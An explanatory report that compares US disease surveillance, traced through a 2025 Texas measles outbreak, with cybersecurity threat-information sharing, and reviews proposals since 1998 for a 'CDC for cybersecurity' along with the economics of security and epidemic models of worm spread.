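# Disease surveillance as a model for sharing cybersecurity threat information

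## How disease surveillance and cyber threat sharing work

Public health surveillance is the continuing collection, analysis and distribution of health data so that someone can act on it. Cybersecurity information sharing is a looser term for how firms, government agencies and security specialists tell one another about attacks on computers and the weaknesses that make attacks possible. Since 1998, US officials and researchers have proposed modeling the country's handling of cyber threats on its handling of disease, and in particular on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that compiles national figures on illness. American doctors report cases of disease to local and state health departments under state law, and the states voluntarily pass data on to the CDC.

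### Forms of disease surveillance

Before 1963, health officials used "surveillance" to mean closely monitoring people exposed to a dangerous infection so that they could quarantine anyone who fell ill, according to Choi (2012) in *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*. In 1963 Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, applied the term to diseases instead. He defined it as continuously tracking where and how often a disease occurs, through systematic reports, and sending the results to everyone who had contributed and to others who needed them. His definition did not include responsibility for controlling the disease. Choi adopts a definition that ties the data more closely to planning and evaluating public health action. A department that only counts cases and files the totals away is not doing surveillance under this definition.

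Most surveillance for vaccine-preventable diseases is passive, meaning that doctors, hospitals and laboratories send reports to the health department when they find a case. *Chapter 19* of the CDC's surveillance manual explains that the national system for notifiable diseases (those that doctors or laboratories must report by law) works this way. In active surveillance, health department staff regularly contact doctors or hospitals, often every week, to ask whether they have seen the disease. Active surveillance costs more and finds little when a disease is rare, so departments mostly use it during outbreaks and influenza seasons.

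In a sentinel system, a health department recruits a limited number of clinics or hospitals to report regularly on particular conditions, rather than trying to count every case. This suits influenza, because officials usually want to know the trend and don't plan to investigate each patient.

Syndromic surveillance starts earlier, with symptoms, often before a diagnosis. Emergency departments send in a record of each visit, without names, giving the patient's main complaint, location and any diagnosis codes. According to the CDC's *About NSSP*, which describes the national programme, 85% of US emergency departments take part, and many of them send their data within 24 hours of a visit. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that the CDC adopted in 2014 to sort these records.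 The software processes the free text in which staff have typed the reason for the visit, corrects some misspellings, and assigns a complaint such as "nausea" or "vomiting" to a gastrointestinal group. Statistical tests then produce an alert when the count for a group is unusually high. The tests do not flag low counts, which more often come from a closed clinic or a computer fault than from an emergency. An alert gives an epidemiologist a place to look but does not establish that there is an outbreak, and experienced users do not act on alerts alone.

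A health department can use several of these methods at once. In a measles outbreak, it may take reports from doctors, call hospitals to ask about other cases, and watch emergency-room data for fever with a rash.

### One measles case, from the clinic to the CDC and back

On 29 January 2025, the South Plains Public Health District, a local health department in west Texas, alerted the state to an unvaccinated school-aged child with measles in Gaines County, on the New Mexico border. By then, two Gaines County children with confirmed measles had needed hospital care in the city of Lubbock, according to the Texas Medical Association's *DSHS Urges Measles Monitoring as More Cases Confirmed*. *Notes from the Field*, by Crisp, Milton and colleagues, describes the official response from the alert onward.

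Doctors, hospitals, laboratories and schools in Texas must report any patient they suspect of having a notifiable condition, even before the diagnosis is certain. According to *Notifiable Conditions*, from the Texas Department of State Health Services (DSHS), the report should include the patient's name, date of birth, address and telephone number, the date the illness began, the method of diagnosis, and the physician's own details. The City of Waco's *Texas Notifiable Conditions* lists measles among the diseases to report immediately. During the outbreak, the state asked doctors to call while the patient was still with them so that officials could arrange testing and start asking about contacts.

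The doctor also takes a throat or nasal swab and a blood sample. The laboratory tests the swab for the virus's genetic material and the blood for antibodies. Doctors need both tests because they work best at different times. The CDC manual's chapter on measles, *Chapter 7*, explains that the genetic test is most sensitive in the first three days of the rash, when antibodies may not yet show. The laboratory reports a positive result separately from the doctor, so the health department can learn of a case even if the doctor forgets to report it. Some laboratories also identify the strain, which helps officials link cases or rule out a link. In the first month of the Texas outbreak, laboratories obtained a genotype from 106 of 348 specimens, and all 106 were the same type.

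Once the local department has the report, its staff examine the period 7 to 21 days before the rash appeared to find where the patient caught the virus. They also list everyone the patient may have infected, from four days before the rash to four days after. Contacts who cannot show that they are immune may receive the vaccine within 72 hours of exposure or an injection of antibodies within six days. Those who take neither may have to stay away from school or work for three weeks. In Gaines County this stage often went no further than the interview. Crisp and colleagues found that many people declined to name their household members or contacts.

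The state health department then informs the CDC. The CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* distinguishes this voluntary step, called case notification, from case reporting, in which state law requires doctors and laboratories to inform health departments. For measles, the CDC asks for an email within 24 hours, followed by an electronic record in the national system. These records don't include patients' names, which only the local investigators need and which they already have.

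State laws require doctors to report diseases, so the list of reportable diseases varies by state. Some states send the CDC no cases of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection, because they do not require doctors to report it, according to the CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*. The CDC and a council of state epidemiologists review the national list every year, but states do not have to send data on the diseases it includes.

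States also shared information with each other. *Measles Outbreak*, by Stanislawski, Romero and colleagues, recounts that Texas told New Mexico on 30 January about two confirmed measles cases in Gaines County, and New Mexico sent out a statewide alert the next day. On 9 February, New Mexico's health department learned of a suspected case in a child in Lea County, just across the border, and the state laboratory confirmed measles two days later. Two adults in the county also tested positive that week, and the state declared an outbreak on 14 February. The three patients had no known connection apart from living in Lea County.

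In the last step, health agencies turn case data into instructions and send them back to doctors. When Gaines County had six cases, the state issued an alert, Texas DSHS's *Measles Outbreak in Gaines County, Texas* (2025), with directions on testing and reporting. It also changed the vaccination schedule for residents so that infants aged 6 to 11 months, normally too young for the measles vaccine, would get an early dose. On 7 March, with 208 confirmed cases in the two states, a national health advisory from the CDC (2025) repeated the Texas schedule for people in the affected counties. It asked doctors nationwide to consider measles in anyone with a fever and rash who had recently been abroad or in an outbreak area, and to isolate such patients, notify the health department and test. Doctors in Ohio or Maine thus received advice based partly on the illness of a few children in west Texas.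 The CDC also sent staff to help and had public information translated for the community at the centre of the outbreak.

Texas declared its measles outbreak over on 18 August, after 762 confirmed cases and two deaths. The United States has since lost its measles elimination status, as Goodman reported in *After 26 years, the US has lost its measles elimination status* (2026). The CDC's definition of elimination requires at least 12 months without continuous spread and an adequate surveillance system, because a country without one could not know whether the spread had stopped.

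### What people mean by cyber information sharing

Cyber threat sharing has no sequence as settled as that of disease surveillance, and the term covers exchanges that have little in common. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, list incidents, good practice, technical indicators, vulnerabilities and defensive measures among the things organisations might share. Notices to customers after a data breach are another kind of exchange, with a different audience.

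| Kind | What it contains | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Threat indicator | A technical trace of an attack, such as an internet address or file fingerprint, that others can search for or block | Between security vendors, industry groups, government agencies and firms, often by automatic feed |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use | From the finder to the manufacturer, then to the public |
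| Incident report | An account of an attack that affected a particular organisation | From the victim to police, a government agency or an industry group |
| Good practice | Advice on settings, backups, training and recovery | From agencies, vendors and industry groups to anyone interested |
| Breach notice | A warning that someone may have obtained a person's data | From the victim to customers or employees, and often to state officials |

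A firm can share indicators, such as a list of hostile internet addresses, without admitting that an attack succeeded, but reporting an incident means admitting it. A vulnerability may be discovered before anyone has exploited it, so there may be no victim to describe. Most of the organisations that Sedenberg and Dempsey studied shared indicators, which defenders use to block attacks or to search their own records for signs of past ones.

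Various kinds of organisation handle this information. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) publish warnings and help organisations deal with attacks. A CERT may serve a single company, a university or a whole country. The US national team, US-CERT, was part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its work has since passed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the same department in 2018. CISA publishes vulnerabilities and advice, takes incident reports and runs an automated exchange of indicators.

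An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which firms in one sector share threat information. The 1998 presidential directive that led to the ISACs proposed a single centre for all of private industry, but sectors set up their own, and by 2018 there were more than 20. The financial services ISAC had about 7,000 members in October 2017. Its size led to smaller groups, including one formed by eight of the largest US banks. Many exchanges, both within and outside ISACs, mark messages with the "traffic light protocol", a set of colours that show how widely a recipient may share them.

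Security vendors hold much of the raw threat data because their software runs on customers' machines. Antivirus companies long ago agreed to exchange the signatures their products use to recognise viruses, and to compete on ease of use and support instead. Sedenberg and Dempsey describe more private exchanges among small groups of vetted individuals, who trust one another because they know each other personally and who remain members when they change jobs.

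Police and intelligence agencies take part in threat sharing for their own purposes. The FBI and the Secret Service investigate computer crime and send warnings to businesses. The Secret Service has run regional task forces that new members joined by referral, and only the Service could post to their email lists. Intelligence agencies may know a lot about foreign attackers, but much of it is classified, so recipients need secure premises and staff with security clearances. One federal programme dealt with this by giving classified information to four large companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which used it to protect their customers.

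### One ransomware intrusion

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. In this example, the victim is an invented office furniture maker with 400 employees, two IT staff and a contract with an outside security company. The attack follows a common course, and the channels for sharing information about it are real.

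The first useful information arrives before the attack. The manufacturer of the firm's remote-access equipment has found a vulnerability and released a patch, and CISA has added the flaw to its public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The firm's two IT staff are busy with other work, so nobody installs the patch or passes the warning on.

Ten days later, an intruder exploits the flaw. Security software on one server flags an unfamiliar program and deletes it. A trained analyst might suspect something larger and recognize that the program's fingerprint and the address it contacted were indicators worth sharing. If nobody reads the alert, or the staff attribute it to an ordinary virus, no one outside the firm learns anything.

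When attackers encrypt a firm's servers, the firm may call its insurer and its lawyer, who bring in a company that investigates such incidents. The company's analysts can usually work out how the intruders got in if the logs survive, but a firm in a hurry to reopen may wipe and rebuild its machines, which destroys the evidence. Investigators also often report to the lawyer, in the hope of keeping their findings out of any later court case, and the lawyer may advise the firm not to show the report to anyone else.

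If the investigators recover the attackers' tools and addresses, they can update their own company's products to recognize them and protect its customers. Other vendors' customers benefit only if the company publishes its findings or belongs to an exchange such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, a closed group of security vendors that share data.

The furniture maker could also send the indicators to an ISAC for manufacturers. Membership is voluntary, and a firm that never joined may not know whom to call. A member can choose a restrictive traffic-light colour, which limits the details to a few recipients. Otherwise the ISAC can remove the firm's name and circulate the rest. Other sectors will see the indicators only if the ISAC passes them on, or if one of its members does so with permission.

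The firm decides separately whether to report the attack to the FBI. Agents may recognise the attackers from other cases and be able to help, but they may withhold details while they investigate. CISA also takes voluntary reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for compulsory reports, but only from certain firms in sectors such as energy and health care, and probably not from a furniture maker. CISA may never hear of the attack unless the firm reports it. It can compare the firm's account with others and publish an advisory on the attackers' methods without naming the victims. The advisory may leave out what intelligence agencies know about the group because that information is classified.

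The stolen files include payroll records, so the firm has to write to its employees. Every US state has a law requiring notice to residents when someone obtains certain kinds of personal data about them. These laws would not have required any letters if the attackers had taken only furniture designs. The letters describe what was in the files and how to watch for fraud, but they seldom contain anything another firm could use to defend itself.

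Weeks later, CISA's advisory reaches a second furniture maker. Someone there has to load the addresses and fingerprints into the security software and search the firm's logs for them. If that firm also has two busy IT staff, the advisory may sit unused in an inbox.

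## Who proposed a CDC for cybersecurity, and what they argued

The comparison entered US policy on 22 May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), usually known as Directive 63. It concerned the protection of critical infrastructure, the systems on which the economy and government depend, such as power grids, banks, telephone networks and pipelines. Under an annex to the directive, officials were to "strongly encourage" companies to create a single information sharing and analysis centre. The companies would design the centre themselves, and it "may emulate particular aspects of such institutions as" the CDC. The annex singles out the CDC's frequent exchange of information with private and non-federal bodies.

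The centre would have collected information from companies on vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions, removed sensitive details, and passed the results to industry and the government. It would also have compiled baseline statistics on each kind of infrastructure, acted as a clearinghouse between sectors and kept a library of past data. It would have had no part in regulation or law enforcement.

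The same annex assigned investigation to a different body. It authorised the FBI to expand an existing unit into a National Infrastructure Protection Center, staffed by FBI and Secret Service investigators alongside people from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. This centre would issue warnings, investigate attacks and coordinate the government's response. Directive 63 thus gave a private library and a police-led centre separate parts of the work that a single health department does. In Gaines County, the officials who took reports of measles also traced contacts and offered vaccine, whereas a company that wanted the government's help during an attack would, under the directive, turn to criminal investigators.

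The drafters preferred voluntary participation and market incentives, and reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed. In a second annex, they ordered studies of the liability companies might incur by sharing information, of legal obstacles, and of ways to protect trade secrets and classified material. Liability was still a concern 17 years later, when Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to give legal protection to firms that share threat indicators.

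### Why the single centre never appeared

Nobody built the centre that the directive described, according to a former National Security Council staff member cited in *Malware and Disease* (Smith, 2016), a history of cyber defence and disease surveillance based on archives and more than a dozen interviews. Instead, setting up separate ISACs became a business opportunity, and at least 19 sectors got one.

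The directive's structure may have pushed companies that way. It gave each sector a federal department, a senior official as liaison and a private-sector coordinator, and it called for a separate plan for each sector. A bank would therefore already have been dealing with the Treasury and with other banks. Smith does not think the division by sector was inevitable, since a small firm and a multinational in the same industry may differ as much in their security needs as a bank and a power company do. The division also left no ISAC responsible for compiling figures for all sectors. The strategist Peter Singer told a congressional committee in *Cyber-Deterrence And The Goal of Resilience* (2017) that only 25% of key industry players had taken part in ISACs the previous year, the same share as in 2014.

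Directive 63 was at least the fourth failed attempt to create a central body. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the 60,000 to 80,000 computers then on the internet. Reviewers blamed poor communication for the slow response, and the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team, CERT/CC. One of its founders told Smith that the agency had stressed from the start that the team had no authority, and it encouraged other organisations to form their own teams. In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked for a focal point for internet security under the White House science office. In 1991 the National Research Council recommended that the government help to establish a non-governmental one. CERT/CC made a similar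 proposal in 1997. None of these three proposals produced a central body.

Smith argues that political choice explains most of the difference between American cyber defence and public health. Defending against malware or disease requires someone to collect data, analyse them and report to people who can act. Yet American cyber defence is more private, voluntary and decentralised than disease surveillance. He attributes this to timing. The CDC dates from 1946, when the United States was founding public agencies at home and abroad. Threats to computer networks became serious in the 1980s and 1990s, when both parties wanted to cut government and argued mainly over how much. The internet had begun on public infrastructure with military money, so a public agency to monitor it would not have been unusual.

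Professional and political interests, as well as biology, also shaped public health. Around 1900, many doctors opposed reporting tuberculosis and venereal disease because they saw it as unpaid labour and a threat to their authority. Health officials such as Hermann Biggs won them over by promising not to encroach on private practice. The young CDC was at real risk of being merged into the National Institutes of Health, and it survived by making itself useful to the states. Langmuir, who later gave surveillance its modern meaning, cited the danger of biological weapons during the Korean War to justify the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the CDC's corps of field investigators.

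This history is good evidence that the nature of malware did not require 19 separate centres, but weaker evidence that a single centre would have worked. Comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of ideology because they differ in many other ways. Smith himself notes that malware does not kill, that it usually has an author who means harm, and that commercial vendors sell much of the defence against it. A cyber agency founded in 1998 would have had to ask for data from companies that made money from that data. Smith leaves open which of the two systems performs better.

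His account also gives a reason to be cautious about imitating the CDC, because copying its formal structure would not give a new agency its money or its standing with the people who submit reports. The CDC's influence over state health departments rests on decades of service and on more than $3 billion a year in grants for domestic public health. US-CERT, the national response team, started with a few dozen people, while the CDC started with hundreds.

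### Four things that "CDC" can mean

Later proposals also used the CDC as a model, but for different functions. Some called for a clearinghouse, which receives information and passes it on. Others called for a statistical office, which turns reports into rates and trends, or for a trusted civilian broker that companies will talk to because it is not a police force, a spy agency or a competitor. The most ambitious called for a body with investigators and powers to intervene, which can examine an outbreak and stop it. The real CDC does something of each, although state and local health departments hold most of the power to act on a case of disease. Directive 63 called for a clearinghouse with a statistical office attached.

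In 2002 the computer scientists Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control" to deal with computer worms. Recent worms had infected hundreds of thousands of computers within hours, and the three calculated that a better-designed worm could spread in minutes or even tens of seconds. At that time specialists identified outbreaks by writing to one another on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. The center would place sensors around the internet, keep experts on call to analyze new worms, and distribute software agents able to block or isolate a worm's traffic. Machines would have to do much of the detection because people could not identify the fastest worms in time.

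Their centre is the clearest case of a body with investigators and powers to intervene. Its powers would have gone well beyond the CDC's, since it would have watched and interrupted traffic on networks it did not own. The three acknowledged that no existing institution had the authority to do this. They left open who would control the agents, who would have to host them and who would pay for any damage the agents did.

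Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice-president, drew on public health in October 2010 but did not call for a new agency. He was concerned about botnets, networks of compromised computers that criminals control remotely. He compared an unprotected computer to an unvaccinated person, who puts others at risk, and proposed checking the health of consumers' devices before giving them unrestricted access to the internet. He preferred voluntary action and market forces, with governments stepping in if those failed. His proposal would allow intervention with hardly any surveillance, because a provider can check a customer's machine without anyone compiling national data. Dark Reading (2011) reported that by February 2011 he no longer thought internet providers should quarantine infected machines, because of concerns about privacy, safety and emergencies.

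Two proposals from August 2014 interpreted the CDC's role very differently. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a talk at the Black Hat conference, the security specialist Dan Geer (2014) reduced the agency to three capabilities: compulsory reporting of communicable diseases, stored data with the skill to tell a statistical anomaly from an outbreak, and "away teams" that take charge on the spot. He considered compulsory reporting the most fundamental and wanted a law requiring organisations to report security failures above some level of severity. They would report less serious failures through a voluntary scheme, like the one 44 airlines were using to share data on near misses. Geer credited the CDC with some of the power to compel disease reporting, but that power belongs to the states.

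Singer made his own case later that month in Wired's *How to Save the Net* (2014), which begins with the reasons companies keep quiet. Technology firms feared damage to their brands, prosecution, and exploitation by the intelligence agencies. Oil companies worried about helping competitors, and energy companies about environmental lawyers. Singer proposed a publicly funded research agency that would share anonymised information with anyone who needed it. The government would appoint its leaders, but its staff would come from a wide range of specialties, to make it more independent and credible. He contrasted it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the police, the federal response team, trade groups and private companies, all of which had mixed motives. He observed that when researchers found the Heartbleed bug in April 2014, people turned to software companies, the media and the NSA for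 answers but didn't fully trust any of them.

Singer's CDC would mainly be a trusted civilian broker, which would address some of the fears he lists better than others. A research agency with no police or intelligence role might reassure a company worried about the NSA. It would do less for an energy company worried about lawyers, who could still try to obtain the reports unless a law prevented them. In his 2017 testimony, Singer kept the idea of a "trusted exchange" and also endorsed a proposal by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations for a cyber version of the Epidemic Intelligence Service. This would be a pool of government experts who would help with training and with preventing and limiting breaches, but would have no power to compel anyone.

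The CyberGreen Institute applied the statistical side of public health internationally. It began under the sponsorship of Japan's national response team and planned to become an independent non-profit in 2016, according to APNIC's *CyberGreen tackles malware* (2015). A former head of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, argued in a post for CyberGreen (2015) that the world needed a trusted international body to collect and share comparative data. The institute measures conditions such as infected and vulnerable machines so that response teams, internet providers and hosting companies can clean them up. From 2022 it scored 250 countries and territories. Its work most resembles the World Health Organization's statistics, rather than the CDC's response to outbreaks. An earlier international body, IMPACT, claimed the CDC as its model, but Smith found that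 it had little following in advanced industrialised countries.

In 2010, while working at Microsoft, CyberGreen's lead scientist, Adam Shostack, examined how malware was spreading. His findings led the company to send out a change to AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program as soon as someone plugged in a memory stick. Shostack reports in *Cyber Public Health workstream* that there were then roughly a million fewer infections a month. The example supports the case for good figures, but the result also owed a lot to Microsoft's position. The company had the data and could also change the software on its customers' machines, which no public agency can do.

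Shostack, Camp and four other researchers brought the statistical idea back to the United States in *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* (2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association. Their first recommendation is a federal bureau of cyber public health statistics. They also recommend a national institute modelled on the CDC, a central data repository and standard reporting. They want to find out whether existing defences work, and point out, for example, that nobody knows whether running antivirus software reduces the incidence of successful attacks. They leave the immediate treatment of attacks to others.

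One of the six, Josiah Dykstra, went further the following year. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) call for a national Cyber Public Health System that would set standards, collect data, fund research and coordinate the response to major incidents. The proposed system is mainly a statistical office, with a clearinghouse and a response role added. Their new argument is economic: a firm that improves its security also protects others who pay nothing for the benefit, so firms left to themselves will spend too little, and government coordination is necessary. They say much less about what powers the government should have and leave open how to structure its involvement.

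| Proposal | What "CDC" mainly stands for | What else it includes | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 63 | Clearinghouse | Statistical office | Private industry |
| Staniford, Paxson and Weaver | Investigators and powers to intervene | Clearinghouse | A national centre with links abroad |
| Charney | Powers to intervene | Very little | Industry first, governments if that fails |
| Geer | Statistical office with compulsory reports | Investigators | Left open |
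| Singer | Trusted civilian broker | Clearinghouse, later also field experts | A civilian federal agency |
| CyberGreen | Statistical office | Trusted broker | An international non-profit |
| Shostack and colleagues | Statistical office | Data repository | The federal government |
| Dykstra and Yurcik | Statistical office | Clearinghouse, coordinated response | The federal government |

Some of these roles conflict. Singer's agency earns companies' trust partly by being separate from the police, whereas Geer was willing to require reporting by law. An agency that can punish firms for not reporting may get more reports but have fewer candid conversations with them. Public health handles this by having states require doctors to report, while the CDC receives records without patients' names. None of the proposals has an obvious equivalent of the state health department, and Smith found that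 state and local governments had developed little capacity for cybersecurity.

### What makes the analogy strong or weak

Proponents of a CDC for cybersecurity argue by analogy that disease surveillance works and cyber threats resemble disease, so a similar system would work against them. The strength of this argument depends mainly on whether cyber threats share the features of disease that make surveillance work, rather than on how many features they share overall.

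Singer mentioned that the two fields share words such as "virus" and "infection". Computer specialists borrowed those words from medicine, so the overlap is no evidence that medical methods will suit computers. Smith puts first a more relevant resemblance, that both threats can spread. The danger to one person or machine therefore depends partly on the condition of the others, which is why a measles case in Gaines County mattered to doctors in New Mexico.

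Differences need the same test. CyberGreen's *Public Health & Cyber Public Health* (2022) points out that computer viruses lack RNA, but this doesn't affect whether a company will report one. A more serious difference, which the report lists among the major ones, is that most cyber incidents are deliberate. Attackers can read an alert and change their methods, which a measles virus cannot do. This damages some parts of the model more than others. For example, police forces still publish useful burglary figures even though burglars adapt to locks and alarms.

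Cybersecurity also has an advantage over public health. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that people can investigate a compromised computer, wipe it and restart it, which they think makes cybersecurity an ideal field for controlled tests of what works. They are right that a machine can be reset, but wiping it does not undo the theft of data that has already been copied.

An analogy can also fail if the model succeeded for a different reason than its imitators think. Dykstra and Yurcik begin by noting that US life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900, and they attribute 25 of those years to public health. But "public health" here includes sewers, clean water and childhood vaccines, and the CDC did not exist until 1946. Surveillance helped officials decide where to use such measures, so the figure is not evidence of what surveillance would achieve in a field that has no equivalent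 of a vaccine.

Their other example, which Shostack and colleagues also give, is more useful. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow mapped deaths around a public water pump on Broad Street. He also compared the customers of two water companies, one of which drew from the Thames further upstream, where there was less sewage. Its customers had 14 times fewer cholera deaths. Snow could make this comparison because, as CyberGreen notes, the British government had begun routinely recording births and deaths 14 years earlier. His work is good evidence for the value of a statistical office that keeps records before anyone knows what they will be needed for, but it has little bearing on whether banks should send one another lists of hostile internet addresses.

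The more supporters claim a national cybersecurity body would achieve, the more closely cybersecurity must resemble disease control for their argument to hold. If they claim only that the body would produce better figures on breaches, they need to show only that people can count breaches and will report them. If they claim it would reduce breaches, they must also show that someone can act on the figures and that attackers will not simply work around the defenses.

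### The argument in six premises

Together, the proposals provide six premises for the conclusion that the United States should gather and share data on cyber threats through a body like the CDC. No single author sets out the whole argument.

1. Each party's risk depends on others. An unvaccinated child can infect a classroom, and an infected computer can attack strangers. If organisations could protect themselves fully by their own efforts, they might still buy information about threats, but there would be less reason for the public to pay for a centre or for the law to require reports.

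2. People can define the relevant events and count them. Texas could announce 762 confirmed measles cases because its officials had agreed on what a confirmed case was. Cyber defenders would need a similar agreement on what counts as an incident, and some idea of how many organisations or machines could have had one.

3. Those who see the events can be brought to report them. Doctors and laboratories see measles and have a legal duty to report it. A company's own staff, its security vendor or its insurer may see an attack, and each may have reasons to say nothing.

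4. The centre can protect what it receives, and people have grounds to trust it. Health departments can leave out patients' names when they inform the CDC. A company's report may contain trade secrets, or evidence that a plaintiff or regulator could use against it.

5. Wide sharing helps defenders more than attackers. A health alert tells the virus nothing. A warning about a software flaw, or a list of addresses that defenders are blocking, may also reach the people it is meant to stop.

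6. The centre can turn reports into protection. In Texas the reports led to earlier vaccination, tests, and advice to doctors across the country. A cyber centre would need comparable remedies, and recipients with the time and skill to apply them.

Disease surveillance itself only partly meets these conditions. In Gaines County, for example, some people refused to name their contacts. A cybersecurity system could therefore fail to meet several of the conditions and still be worth having.

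The premises also matter more to some bodies than to others. A statistical office depends heavily on the second because it has nothing to publish without a reliable count, but attackers would learn little from its annual rates. A clearinghouse can pass on a hostile address without knowing how many firms it has attacked, though it has to consider who else can read what it shares. The case for Singer's broker rests almost entirely on the fourth premise. A centre that could block malicious traffic itself, as Staniford, Paxson and Weaver wanted, would not have to wait for a furniture maker's two IT staff to read an advisory, but it would need legal authority that no one has given it.

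## Does one organisation's security depend on everyone else's?

The best-known argument that one organisation's security depends on everyone else's is in Mulligan and Schneider's *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011). They judged that three earlier approaches had failed: prevention, risk management, and deterring attackers by holding them to account. They proposed a doctrine of "public cybersecurity", which treats security as a public good and takes its methods from public health.

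A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. In *Public Cybersecurity and Rationalizing Information Sharing*, Schneider, Sedenberg and Mulligan (2016) argue that cybersecurity meets both conditions, because one person's use of a secure network does not reduce its benefits to others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from those benefits. A healthy population also meets them, since everyone who lives in it is less likely to fall ill. Schneider and her colleagues conclude, as Dykstra and Yurcik later did, that government must step in where people left to themselves spend too little on security. It could restrict what people do with their machines, as it restricts their movements in a quarantine, but only where this benefits everyone. The doctrine does not include compensating victims or punishment for its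 own sake.

The US government had accepted the economic inference in principle by 2003, when its National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace called for government action where "market failures result in under-investment in cybersecurity" (quoted in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, 2008). The International Risk Governance Center, which commissioned the 2016 paper, was more doubtful. According to the paper's preface, the center is "not convinced" that the public-good label would make policy trade-offs easier to resolve.

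### Externalities, public goods and threat information

Supporters of the doctrine tend to conflate three claims: that security has externalities, that security is a public good, and that threat information is a public good. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

Cybersecurity has externalities, which are costs or benefits of one party's actions that fall on others. The Conficker worm, first detected in 2008, infected between 9 and 15 million computers at its peak. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams write in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security* that it did little harm to the machines it infected. It used them, mostly when they were idle, to send spam and attack other systems. Many were in call centres and large offices, where removing the worm would have cost the firm more than leaving it there. Nearly four years after its release, 1.7 million machines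 were still infected.

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that an externality does not prove that a market has failed. A bank that buys every worthwhile defence to protect its own money also protects its customers, and a subsidy might not change what it buys. Conficker looks like a real failure, because the owners of infected computers did not make a repair that other people needed.

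The claim that security as a whole is a public good is harder to defend. In *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, Powell (2005) found that financial firms were putting more and more resources into security, which they would have been unlikely to do if most of the benefit had gone to others. This spending shows that security brings its buyer a private return, but not that the firms spent enough, since a bank can spend heavily on protecting itself and still ignore the harm its machines do to others. Powell also raises a difficulty for any national agency. If a single insecure computer anywhere can start a chain of attacks, as the former homeland security chief Tom Ridge had said, American policy can't remove the danger.

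Rosenzweig (2012) told the Senate in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing and the Freedom of Information Act* that security is a bundle of goods, most of them private. Firms buy and sell antivirus software much as they do locks, and the owner of an intrusion detection system decides whose network it monitors. The overall security of the internet is closer to a public good, but no firm can buy it alone.

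Rosenzweig reserved the term "classic public good" for information about threats and vulnerabilities, but this information is often what economists call a club good, which many people can share but a gatekeeper can withhold. As with a public good, a second firm can use the information to block a hostile address without weakening the first firm's block, at least until the attackers notice and move. But access is often restricted. Security vendors sell feeds of indicators by subscription, and ISACs send alerts to their members, often with a traffic-light colour that further limits who can see them. CISA's open list of exploited vulnerabilities is a public good only because CISA chooses to publish it.

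The gatekeeping gives members a reason to pay. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, argues that firms acting separately may buy too many locks and safes but produce too little security information, because each can use what the others find. They may therefore need collective organisations, which Kobayashi thinks should deliberately protect the information they produce. Paid feeds and ISACs show that threat information can be produced without a public body. But a furniture maker that isn't a member still goes without a warning that would cost almost nothing to copy. This is a reason for a public clearinghouse, though a weaker one than if nobody would collect the information at all.

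### Contagion in people and in machines

In their slide presentation *A Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*, Mulligan and Schneider linked patching computers to herd immunity, the protection that immune people give to those around them. Epidemiologists can calculate how much immunity a population needs for this protection.

The simplest model divides a population of N people into those who can catch a disease (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who are immune. An infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible, but only a share S/N of the people they meet can catch it. A fraction γ of infectious people recover each day. The number of infectious people therefore changes at the rate

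dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI

The ratio R = β/γ is the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, one case infects an average of R(1 − v) people. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, that is, when v exceeds 1 − 1/R.

Textbooks usually put R for measles between 12 and 18. With R at 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of the people who receive them, so about 96% of the population needs both doses. In a town where only 80% are immune, each case infects three others on average. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but people don't, so a state can be above the threshold on average while a close-knit community within it is far below.

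Some computer worms fit this model better than measles does. Code Red, which spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, tried to infect machines at random internet addresses, which is almost exactly the even mixing that the equation assumes. In the same 2002 paper that proposed a Cyber-Center for Disease Control, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted a version of the model without recovery to the hourly count of the worm's probes at one site, and the curve followed the outbreak closely. Early on, each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour.

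The worm was programmed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, and it started again on 1 August at a rate of only 0.7 an hour. Its code had not changed, so the three inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to about 40% of its earlier level. Owners who had patched their servers had slowed the worm for everyone else, which is some of the most direct evidence in cybersecurity for the first premise.

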